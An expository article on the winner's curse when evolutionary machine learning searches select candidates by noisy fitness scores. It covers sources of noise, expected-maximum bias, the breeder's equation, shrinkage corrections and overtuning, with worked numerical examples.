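# The winner's curse from noisy fitness scores in evolutionary machine learning

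## Evolutionary search in machine learning and where its scores get noise

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods modelled loosely on natural selection. A program scores a collection of possible solutions, copies the better ones with small random changes, drops some of the rest, and repeats. Machine learning researchers use it to find network designs, training settings, ways of combining existing models, prompts and whole programs. A *candidate* is anything a search scores and may copy. Its *fitness score* is the measured number the search uses to select candidates, usually accuracy on a set of questions or images, or mean reward over episodes of a game.

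A fitness score is an estimate of a candidate's *true quality*, which is the average score it would get over unlimited fresh measurements of the intended kind. Any single score differs from this average by some amount of luck. A search that picks candidates for their high scores tends to pick lucky ones, so the winner's score tends to be higher than its true quality. This upward bias is usually called the *winner's curse*. How much harm it does depends on where the luck comes from and whether copies of a candidate inherit that luck.

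### The loop

In a made-up example, a researcher wants a good image classifier and starts with five network designs, A to E, called the *population*. She trains each one and measures its accuracy on 1,000 images: A gets 71%, B 68%, C 74%, D 70% and E 66%. The program draws three designs at random, say A, B and D, and takes the best, A, as the *parent*. It copies A's design and makes one random change, called a *mutation*, perhaps swapping one type of layer for another. The result is the child, F. The program trains F, which scores 73%, adds it to the population and removes one of the others to keep the number at five. Then it draws three designs again. After some thousands of rounds, it returns the design with the highest score it has recorded.

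Mutation changes candidates without regard to fitness, so only selection directs the search. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes evolution as "random search plus selection".

The rule in the example, taking the best of a random sample, is called *tournament selection*. The sample size S sets how greedy the search is. With S = 1, every candidate is equally likely to become a parent. Real and colleagues used a population of 100 and samples of 25, drawn with replacement. The top scorer then appears in about 22% of samples and becomes the parent each time, compared with 2% of samples if S were 2. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg calculated how selection pressure grows with tournament size and extended the calculation to noisy scores.

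The other common rule is *truncation selection*: rank the whole population and let only the top share, say the best fifth, serve as parents.

Either rule can quickly fill a population with copies. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* tracks the births and deaths of each class of candidate under several rules, assuming exact scores and no mutation. By their formula, a single best candidate takes over almost all of a population of 256 in ten or eleven generations when each tournament has two candidates.

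### What a copy contains

Three systems recur in what follows, and they copy quite different things.

In *architecture search*, a child network inherits its parent's design. Real and colleagues at Google gave each child one mutation and trained it from scratch, without the parent's weights, for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) before scoring it. One of their experiments covered 20,000 models.

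*Population-based training* trains many networks in parallel (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017, *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*). From time to time, it replaces a weak network's weights and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) with those of a strong one, changes the hyperparameters slightly, and continues training.

*Evolutionary model merging* searches for ways to combine already trained models. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) evolved recipes for mixing the weights of several language models or for passing text through layers taken from each. The search involves no training, so each recipe can be scored as soon as the merged model is built.

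### Selection sets, held-out sets and seeds

Machine learning practitioners usually split their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust a network's weights and the validation set to compare candidates. A plainer name for the validation set is the *selection set*, since candidates are selected by their scores on it. The test set should be used only to estimate how good the final choice is. This makes it a *held-out set*, meaning that nobody has used its items to choose anything. It stops being held out once somebody picks a candidate by its score there. Akiba and colleagues kept the selection and test sets separate in their main weight-mixing search, with 1,069 translated maths problems for selection and 250 others for the final test.

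A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. During training, it typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. During evaluation, it fixes which answers a language model samples. Rerunning the same procedure with a different seed gives another random sample of its possible results.

### Three sources of luck

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initial weights and hyperparameter choice all markedly affect benchmark results. An evolutionary search varies hyperparameters on purpose. The noise in its scores comes from training, evaluation and the choice of items.

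**Training noise** is the variation in results when the same recipe is run with different random seeds. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one network with 500 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%, so a half-point difference between two designs may come from the seeds alone.

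Language models' scores can vary much more between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times with identical data and settings. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The lowest-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the other two. Three runs are too few to show how often such a drop happens, but the 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or recipe that they had measured.

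How much this spread matters to a search depends on the size of the differences the search is trying to detect. In *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), retraining the same recipe for a small language model in five-minute runs gave a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Halving the model's depth setting improved the score by 0.353, about nine times as much, so a single run would usually reveal such a change.

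Measuring training noise directly requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) estimate it from a single run, using how much the score varies over the last few saved checkpoints. They trained 20 language models of a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the variation between checkpoints closely tracked the spread between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

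Averaging scores over several training runs reduces training noise, but scoring the same trained weights again does not, because those weights come from a single run. A child that inherits its parent's weights also inherits any luck from the parent's training run, whereas one that receives only the design must be trained afresh, with a new random outcome.

**Evaluation noise** is the variation in score between repeated evaluations of the same trained model. It arises, for example, because language models usually sample their answers at random, or because one episode of a game differs from the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three maths benchmarks, changing only the evaluation seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on two benchmarks of 30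 and 40 problems, where one problem is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. Averaging ten runs made the scores much more stable.

In other cases, retraining adds more noise than evaluation does, so neither source can be assumed in advance to dominate. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) covers a model adapted to find objects in images from a few examples. Evaluating one trained checkpoint under three seeds changed its score by at most 0.51 points, while retraining from three seeds gave standard deviations of 12 to 43% of the mean score.

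Evaluation noise is the easiest kind to reduce, because each new measurement of a candidate is an independent draw, and averaging k measurements divides the noise variance by k. A copy of a candidate also does not inherit the noise if the search scores the copy separately.

**Item error** is the gap between a candidate's score on one fixed selection set and its true quality. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Rerunning the test will always return 50 and 52. But the order could easily flip with a different hundred questions of the same kind, because each model's number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5 across such sets.

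Measuring again on the same items does not reduce item error, so new items are needed. A copy can also inherit this error from its parent, because a lightly changed copy of a set of weights will answer most questions as the parent did, including those the parent got right by chance. Wang found that even separately built models of similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

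Part of this error is harmless to a search, because an easy selection set raises every candidate's score without changing the ranking. Comparing two candidates question by question, called a paired comparison, is therefore more sensitive than comparing scores from different sets. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test without pairing, and by 8 points with it. If the paired comparison also averages over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

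### How training noise and item error mix

Some apparent training noise is luck on particular test items. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated the two by training a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the networks' accuracies on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimates that their true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.033. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by just 0.02 points, so almost all of their advantage was specific to the images used to select them.

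Networks differ more in true quality when training is short or unstable. After 4 epochs, the measured spread was 0.56 points and the true spread was 0.52. Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, 1,000 times and found a measured spread of 2.24 points and a true spread of 2.08. Searches often train candidates briefly to save computing time, so their scores probably reflect more real variation than the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks would suggest.

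### The standard error of a score

If a candidate answers each of n independent items once, and a share p of the answers is right, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The standard error is the typical distance between a candidate's measured accuracy and its average accuracy over endless new test sets of the same size. At 70% accuracy, it is about 4.6 points on 100 items and 1.4 points on 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many items. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so for a score of 70% on 100 items it runs from about 61% to 79%.

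The formula treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs. It also assumes that the items are independent, which is false for many benchmarks because they include several questions about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage.

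Evaluation noise and item error are both inside the formula, and Miller shows how to pull them apart. Let x be a model's chance of answering a given item correctly and σ² the variance of its answers on that item. The variance of the overall score is then

( Var(x) + E[σ²] ) / n,

where the first term comes from the choice of items and the second from the sampling of answers. Asking each item K times and averaging divides the second term by K and leaves the first alone. If the chances x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Two answers per item then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. On 100 items the standard error starts at 5.0 points and can never fall below 2.9 without new items.

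### Which luck affects which system

The mixture of noise follows from what each system copies and how it scores.

| System | Training noise | Evaluation noise | Item error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Present; the child retrains and gets a new draw | Close to none, since a finished classifier gives fixed answers | Present on the 5,000 selection images; inherited only so far as the design itself suits them |
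| Population-based training on games | Present; inherited with the weights | Present, as the score is the mean of the last ten episodes; the copy gets a new draw | None if every episode is new |
| Population-based training on translation | Present; inherited with the weights | Small if the model translates each sentence the same way every time | Present on the fixed validation text; inherited with the weights |
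| Model merging | None from the search itself, though some merging methods drop weight changes at random | Close to none when the model always outputs its most likely next word | Present on the 1,069 selection problems; inherited by similar recipes |

Whether training luck counts as noise depends on what the search is meant to produce. An architecture search looks for a design that other people will train again, so the luck of one training run is noise, and the design's true quality is its average performance over retrainings. Population-based training produces the trained weights themselves, so a network that found a good strategy early by luck really is better. Jaderberg and colleagues count the rapid spread of agents that were "lucky in environment exploration" among the method's benefits. However, the hyperparameters copied with those weights may have had nothing to do with the network's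 success.

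## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

Once a researcher has decided which luck counts as noise, every fitness score splits into two parts:

score = true quality + noise.

Suppose a search scores N candidates, and each score is the candidate's true quality plus noise that is independent of quality. True quality is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e. Depending on the system, the noise comes from training, evaluation, item error or a mixture, and the variances of independent sources add up to e². The highest of the N scores overestimates its candidate's true quality on average, even though each candidate's score is unbiased before selection. The size of the overestimate depends on s, e and N.

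### How far ahead the winner appears to be

The variances of quality and noise add, so the scores spread around m with a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The best score's expected lead over the mean is

κ(N) × √(s² + e²),

where κ(N) is the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Candidates N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
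|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ(N) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives the distribution of the largest of N independent draws. If F(v) is the chance that one draw lies below v, the chance that all N do is F(v)^N. For 100 draws, the density of the maximum exceeds that of a single draw only above about the 95th percentile of single draws.

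Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less to κ than the one before. Even the 20,000 models in one of Real and colleagues' experiments would give a κ of only about 4.0 if they were independent. A common shortcut for estimating κ, √(2 ln N), is too high for ordinary numbers of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of 1.03. For a hundred candidates, it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51.

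### How much of the lead is real

A high score is evidence of high quality and also of good luck. In the normal model, the two share the credit in proportion to their variances. Candidates that score X have an average true quality of

m + h²(X − m), where h² = s² / (s² + e²).

This h² is the *heritability*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. The formula holds at every score, including the winner's. The winner's expected lead therefore splits into a real part, κ(N) × s² / √(s² + e²), and an inflated part, κ(N) × e² / √(s² + e²), which is the winner's curse.

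If 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of exactly 70%, then s = 0 and h² = 0. When each is scored on 100 items, the standard error of a score is about 4.58 percentage points. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate appears to have an accuracy of 70 + 2.51 × 4.58, or about 81.5%. The exact figure is a few tenths of a point lower because accuracy on 100 items is not quite normally distributed. The lead is entirely noise, and on new items the winner would average 70% like the rest.

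Now suppose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise has a variance of 21. The scores have a standard deviation of √(4 + 21) = 5 points, and h², the share of score variance due to true quality, is 4/25, or 0.16. The winner scores about 12.5 points above the 70% mean, but on average only 2 of those points reflect true quality. It appears to have 82.5% accuracy but has 72% on average. With perfect scores, the search would have found a candidate about 5 points above the mean, so the noise reduces real progress by 3 points and inflates the winner's score by 10.5 points.

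The table below keeps the 2-point spread and varies the size of the search and of the selection set.

| Candidates | Items | Apparent lead | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16.2 | 2.6 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 raises the apparent lead by 3.7 points, but only 0.6 of those points are real. Scoring each candidate on 1,000 items instead of 100 halves the apparent lead and doubles the real one. A researcher who looked only at winning scores would wrongly prefer searching more candidates.

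### The breeder's equation

Quantitative geneticists have long used the same arithmetic to predict the results of selective breeding. Their *breeder's equation* is

R = h²S.

The *selection differential*, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average on the measured trait. The *response*, R, is how far their offspring exceed that average. A farmer who breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yield picks some for their good genes and others because they happened to have a good year, which their calves won't inherit.

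For a single winner, S is κ(N) × √(s² + e²), and multiplying it by h² gives R, the real part of the lead. The equation also covers searches that keep many parents. If truncation selection keeps the best fifth of a large population, those parents score on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. In the example with a 2-point spread, S is then about 7 points and R about 1.1. The next generation would therefore average about 71.1% before mutation, and less if mutations are harmful on average.

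It may be hard to tell from the scores how small R is. Copied offspring inherit their parents' item error, so their scores on the same 100 items will fall by much less than 5.9 points.

### Auctions, regression and the optimizer's curse

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. Thaler (1988) traces it to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. When several companies estimate the value of a tract that is worth the same to all of them, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and its estimate tends to be too high. Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse: the winner may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or the tract may merely be worth less than the winner's experts estimated.

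The milder form is the equal-candidates case above, with N estimates of one value in place of N candidates of equal quality. The losses have no counterpart in a search, because they come from bidding against rivals. In one experiment that Thaler describes, business students bid for jars worth $8. Their estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Rational bidders would avoid overpaying by estimating the jar's value on the assumption that their bid is the highest, and then bidding less. In a search, the winner can be overrated even when it is the right choice.

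*Regression to the mean* is the broader tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. It occurs even when no winner is picked, and it affects low scores as well as high ones. In the example with a 2-point spread, the worst-scoring of the 100 candidates has a measured accuracy of about 57.5%, but its true accuracy is 68% on average. The winner's curse is the effect of regression to the mean when the top scorer is always picked.

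The most similar result comes from decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that the chosen option's true value will on average fall below its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They treat the true values as fixed numbers, so they need no assumption about how quality varies across candidates. They also don't assume that the errors are normal or independent.

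Ben-Haim gives the proof in two steps. Let W be the candidate with the best score and B the one with the best true quality. A candidate's error is its score minus its true quality. Since B's quality is at least W's, W's error is at least W's score minus B's quality. Since W's score is at least B's, that difference is at least B's error. B's error averages zero because B was not selected by its score, so W's average error is zero or more.

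The expected disappointment, or the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value, depends on the gaps between the candidates. For three equally good options with independent normal errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. For three evenly spaced options, Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their 2006 paper gives 0.54 when neighbours are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 when they are two apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one because of a mistake in the simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly as the gaps widen than the original figure implied.

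An inflated score doesn't make picking the top scorer a mistake. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) attributes the error to the "naive estimate" of what the choice is worth, not to the choice itself. If all candidates have independent noise of the same size, the top scorer is still the best choice given the scores, although another candidate may well be better ("When noise changes which candidate is chosen").

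### Errors that candidates share

So far, each candidate has had its own luck. Candidates scored on one selection set also share some luck, such as unusually easy questions.

In Smith and Winkler's smallest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option with the higher estimate is overrated on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so choosing between them adds no bias.

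Hu and Tang add this to the normal model by splitting the noise into an error common to all candidates, with variance e_c², and an individual error, with variance e_i². The common error does not affect the ranking. The winner's lead over the other candidates is then κ(N) × √(s² + e_i²), and the real share of it is s² / (s² + e_i²). If half of the noise variance in the example with a 2-point spread is common, the winner's lead falls from 12.5 to 9.6 points, while the real part rises from 2.0 to 2.6. Using the same items for every candidate therefore improves the choice and reduces the inflation.

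An error shared by all candidates still affects the winner's absolute score. The effect averages out over many possible evaluation sets, but a researcher with only one set cannot tell from the scores whether the error raised or lowered them.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, follow the bias as it builds up over a shared validation set, one item at a time. After some number of items, one model is in the lead. The *selection premium* of the next item is the expected benefit of waiting to see it before naming the leader, compared with naming the leader now. Adding the same amount to every model's total leaves the premium unchanged. It is largest when the models are tied, and it drops to zero when no result on the next item could change the leader. For models of equal quality, the premiums of all n items add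 up to the expected surplus of the winner.

This surplus of right answers grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of test items, so its share of the items shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the equal-candidates example, the winner has about 11.5 lucky answers on 100 items. On 400 items it would have about 23, a bias of 5.7 percentage points. On any long test, the leader after a quarter of the items already has about half the surplus that the final winner will have. Correlation between the models changes the size of the surplus but not its growth with √n.

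Luck is also expected to inflate the winner's score most when all candidates are equally good. The winner's luck cannot exceed the luckiest candidate's, and the two are always equal only if the luckiest candidate always wins. When candidates differ in quality, a better candidate with less luck sometimes wins instead. De la Pena and colleagues also prove that differences in quality can reduce, but never increase, the amount by which the top score is expected to exceed the best model's true quality.

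### The effective number of candidates

Near-copies are the extreme case of shared luck. If a population of 100 consists of ten families of ten identical models, and each model always gives the same answers, there are only ten different scores, so the relevant value is κ(10) = 1.54 rather than κ(100) = 2.51.

In most populations, candidates share some of their noise. Statisticians describe the resulting bias by the *effective number of candidates*, which is how many independent candidates would produce the same bias. If 100 equally good candidates share half of their noise variance, the expected lead of the best-scoring one shrinks by a factor of √0.5, from 2.51 to 1.77 standard errors, the same as for 16 independent candidates. If they share 80%, the effective number is below five.

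*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint from August, measured the bias and the effective number for prompts. The usual way to choose a prompt is to run N of them on a small selection set and report the winner's score there. The data were four correctness matrices, which record which items each prompt got right. They cover two small language models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj) and the topic of a news story (AG News). Storing the answers made it possible to repeat the selection many times without rerunning the models, with N from 1 to 100 and the number of items, m, from 20 to 200.

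The bias grew with N and shrank roughly as 1/√m, as the theory predicts. On Subj, it reached 8.8 percentage points with 100 prompts and 100 items.

Two estimation methods both put the effective number of independent prompts at about 1.5 to 3.5 in pools of 105 to 111. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, the opposite of the expected result. Their effective number was about 2 to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations.

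These counts seem too low to explain the 8.8 points. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so even four independent normal draws would give a bias of only about 5. It would take about 16 to reach 8.8. The preprint also describes correlation as raising the bias above the textbook case of independent candidates, whereas in the model above correlation lowers it. The counts are good evidence that the prompts in a pool are very similar, but they should not be used as N in κ(N) to predict the bias.

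The study then compared six ways of reporting the winner's score, including no correction. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent subtracted so much that it did worse than no correction. One based on the effective number of independent prompts matched or beat all the others on mean squared error.

The results also held in an evolutionary search. On all three tasks, the bias in EvoPromptGA, a genetic algorithm for prompts, fell within the 90% range predicted by resampling the stored answers. Best-of-N selection from a fixed pool therefore models the inflation reasonably well in at least this kind of search.

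When the total number of answers, N × m, was fixed and accuracy was already near its ceiling, the best plan used almost all the answers to test candidates on more items. On a task with room for improvement, testing more candidates kept helping. The normal model explains this by the spread in quality among candidates. When the spread is wider, there are larger differences to find, and less precise scores are enough to find them. With 10,000 answers, independent candidates, an average accuracy of 70% and a 2-point spread, the winner's true quality peaks at about 20 candidates on 500 items each. With a 5-point spread, it peaks at about 60 candidates.

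Near-copies reduce the number of effective candidates in a population. The best score is then less inflated, but this can hide the fact that the search also has fewer real differences to select from.

### Shrinking the winner's score

The formula for h² also gives a correction. Instead of the winner's score X, a researcher can report

m + h²(X − m),

which pulls the score towards the population mean. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. In the example with a 2-point spread, a winning score of 82.5% shrinks to 70 + 0.16 × 12.5 = 72%, the winner's average true quality.

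Smith and Winkler recommend shrinkage in its general, Bayesian form. The analyst combines the noisy estimates with a prior distribution, which describes how true values vary before any measurement. Smith and Winkler explain why this works in a passage that a reader quotes under the post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. An ordinary score is unbiased for a given true quality, meaning that repeated measurements of the same candidate average out to its true quality. But a researcher choosing a winner knows only the scores and has to infer the qualities. The shrunken estimate is correct on average given the scores, so it stays correct on average for whichever candidate the researcher uses those scores to choose.

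Shrinkage can change the ranking of candidates if some scores are noisier than others; otherwise it changes only the estimates. Suppose candidate A scores 78% on 50 items and candidate B scores 76% on 1,000, and true scores again have a mean of 70% and a 2-point spread. A's estimate shrinks to 70.7% and B's to 73.9%, so B is the better choice.

Shared errors require a further adjustment. In Hu and Tang's version, the estimate for a candidate with score X_k, in a group of N with average score X̄, is

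μ + h_w²(X_k − X̄) + g(X̄ − μ),

where μ is the mean expected before measurement, h_w² = s² / (s² + e_i²) and g = s² / (s² + e_i² + N e_c²). A candidate's lead over its own group shrinks by the factor h_w², which ignores the common error. The group's lead over expectations shrinks by g, which is tiny if N is large and there is a common error. The true average of many candidates rarely strays far from μ, so a surprisingly high group average mostly means an easy selection set.

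All of this requires numbers that researchers seldom have. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions would come from, and a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that shrunken estimates still depend on prior guesses and may mask old mistakes. The standard error formula gives e, except for the part due to training noise. The true spread s is harder to estimate. The usual method is to subtract the noise variance from the variance of the scores, which in the running example gives s² = 25 − 21 = 4. But the variance of 100 scores has a standard error of about 14%, or 3.5 here. If the estimate of s² were one standard error too low, h² would be about 0.02, and if it were one standard error too high, h² would be 0.26. The winner's estimated quality could therefore range from 70.3% to 73.3%. That is still far closer to the truth than 82.5%, but the range is too wide to show whether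 the search found anything.

Scoring the winner once on held-out items avoids overrating it, since an unbiased estimate of one fixed candidate needs no prior. This requires items that the search never uses. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting method of this kind, which repeatedly splits the data and accounts for the selection.

### When the bell curve is the wrong shape

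Shrinkage by h² uses only the spread of true quality, but populations with the same spread can have very different distributions. How overrated the winner is depends on the top of the population, while the spread may come from candidates further down.

Broken candidates are common, and they can make the formula correct too little. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates have a true accuracy of 70%, and ten damaged by a bad mutation have 40%. The mean is 67% and the standard deviation of quality is 9 points, which makes h² about 0.79 on 100 items. The winner will almost certainly be one of the 90 good candidates, with a score of about 81%. The formula shrinks this to about 78%, but the true accuracy is 70%. Nearly all the real variation is between good and broken candidates, so it doesn't help to separate the good ones. Hu and Tang's "Repeated selection on one validation set in self-improving language-model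 systems" reports the same problem in practice. When language models rewrote their own instructions, a few rewrites were disastrous, and the normal formula made scores look more reliable than they were.

Rare breakthroughs cause the opposite error, in which the formula underestimates the winner. Suppose 99 candidates have a true accuracy of 70% and one has 90%. As in the running example, the standard deviation of true accuracy is about 2 points and h² is about 0.16. The outstanding candidate will nearly always win, with a score around 90%. The formula shrinks that score to about 73%, even though a candidate with a true accuracy of 70% would almost never score 90% on 100 items.

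*Tweedie's formula* drops the assumption that quality is normal. de la Pena and colleagues give it as

estimate = z + σ² × (log f)′(z),

where z is the candidate's score, σ² the noise variance and f the density of scores across all candidates. The last factor is the slope of log f at z. If the density falls steeply at z, there are many more candidates just below than just above, so a score of z probably belongs to a lucky candidate from below. If the scores are normal, the formula reduces to shrinkage by h². It still requires normal noise of known size, and it needs the slope of f at the winner's score, where there is only one candidate from which to estimate it.

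## When noise changes which candidate is chosen

Noise can inflate a candidate's score, which misleads readers, and it can lead a search to choose a candidate that is actually worse than one it rejected. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Why the top scorer is usually the best bet

If every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the top scorer also has the highest expected quality. If the noise is normal, this holds even when true quality is not normally distributed. No other way of choosing from the same scores does better on average.

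Prior knowledge about particular candidates can change which one is chosen. Suppose one candidate scores 80% but comes from a family of designs that averages 60%, and another scores 76% but comes from a family that averages 70%. With an h² of 0.16, their expected true accuracies are 63.2% and 71.0%, so the second is the better choice.

Without such knowledge, the higher scorer is the best bet, but it is often the worse candidate. In the running example, where true quality has a 2-point spread and each candidate answers 100 items, the higher scorer of two random candidates is truly better only 63% of the time. With 1,000 items, it is better 80% of the time.

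Tuning on the test set can inflate scores with almost no harm to the choice of model. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language benchmarks. For each of eight architectures per benchmark, they drew 30 random data splits and trained 30 hyperparameter settings on each split. They picked the best setting once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. Picking by test accuracy inflated the test score on every benchmark, but only mildly compared with the variation between data splits. In many cases both methods picked the same model. Tuning every architecture on the test set barely changed their ranking. Each architecture had the same number of tries, so the inflation was probably similar for all and largely cancelled out. It would not cancel out if only one competitor tuned on the test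 set.

### Unequal noise

When some candidates have noisier scores than others, the top scorer may no longer be the best choice. Suppose training recipe A averages 70% over many retrainings, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while recipe B averages 69% with a standard deviation of 4. If a search keeps only scores of 74% or more, about 0.003% of A's runs pass and 10.6% of B's, so a run of the worse recipe is over 3,000 times as likely to pass.

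Lowering the threshold far enough reverses the preference. At a threshold of 70.3%, about 37% of each recipe's runs pass. Recipe A passes more often at lower thresholds, and recipe B at higher ones.

*The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) analyses which candidates different selection rules favour when noise differs between candidates. The model has an infinite population and no mutation, and every copy gets a fresh score in each generation.

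Under *proportional selection*, a candidate's chance of being copied is proportional to its score. Each generation multiplies a candidate's share of the population by the ratio of its average score to the population's average score. The candidate with the highest average score therefore eventually takes over, however variable its scores are. This can be slow. Starting from equal shares, A would need about 320 generations to reach 99% of the population.

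Under truncation selection, where the top share θ of the population survives, the eventual winner is the candidate with the highest value of a particular *order statistic*, the score that it exceeds with probability θ. In the proof, the score needed to survive rises every generation until only one candidate still has more than a share θ of its scores above it. If half the population survives, the candidate with the highest median wins, so A beats B by 70 to 69. If only the best fifth survives, B wins, because a fifth of its scores exceed 72.4%, while a fifth of A's exceed only 70.8%.

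Tournament selection may never settle on a winner. Goschin and colleagues show this with a dice game called Die4, in which a player rolls repeatedly and adds up the points but loses everything on a 4. Each candidate is a target total at which the player stops. A target of 16 beats a target of 10 with probability 0.535, 10 beats 22 with probability 0.548, and 22 beats 16 with probability 0.504. With tournaments of two, each target's share of the population therefore grows and shrinks in turn.

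The other rules led to different targets in the same game. In simulations with 100 candidates, truncation selection settled on 10 when half survived and on 22 when a tenth survived, while proportional selection tended towards 16. When Goschin and colleagues allowed every target from 1 to 64, strict truncation needed more than 1,000 candidates to match the theory reliably, and its results were very noisy with fewer than 400.

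Whether a preference for variable candidates is a mistake depends on what the search is for. A is the better choice for someone who will train the recipe once, but B is better for someone who can train it ten times and keep the best weights, if B's spread reflects real differences between the trained networks. The best of ten runs would then average 75.2% for B and 71.5% for A. If B's spread comes only from evaluation noise, keeping the best-scoring run gives no real improvement.

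### When later winners are worse than earlier ones

Many searches keep an *incumbent*, the current best candidate, and replace it whenever a new candidate gets a higher score. When scores are noisy, the incumbent's true quality can fall even though its score can only rise.

In the running example with 100 items, a new incumbent that scores 3 points higher than the old one is truly better by 0.48 points on average, but it is worse 43% of the time. With 1,000 items and the same 3-point lead, the average true gain is about 2 points and the new incumbent is worse 12% of the time.

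Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) name the two harms in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. *Meta-overfitting* is the gap between the incumbent's selection-set score and its true quality. *Overtuning* is how far the incumbent falls short of the truly best incumbent so far. They define both in terms of error, but the following example uses accuracy.

| Incumbent | Selection-set accuracy | True accuracy |
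|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 67% |
| Second | 75% | 73% |
| Third | 78% | 71% |

At the end of this search, meta-overfitting is 78 − 71 = 7 points and overtuning is 73 − 71 = 2 points. If the third incumbent's true accuracy were 74%, meta-overfitting would still be 4 points, but overtuning would be zero. A gap that is the same for every incumbent cannot cause overtuning because it doesn't change their order.

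*Relative overtuning* divides the loss by the largest true improvement over the first candidate, or over a default setting. Here it is 2/(73 − 67), or one third, so the search has lost a third of the improvement it had found. A value above 1, which Schneider and colleagues call severe, means the final choice is worse than the starting point.

Continuing a search can be worthwhile even if it leads to some overtuning. Overtuning cannot be negative, so it appears in some runs even if each replacement helps on average. A search without overtuning can also produce a poor result. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one search tries a single setting and ends with a true error of 35%. Another tries ten settings, reaches 20% and ends at 22%. Only the second search overtunes, but its final error is much lower.

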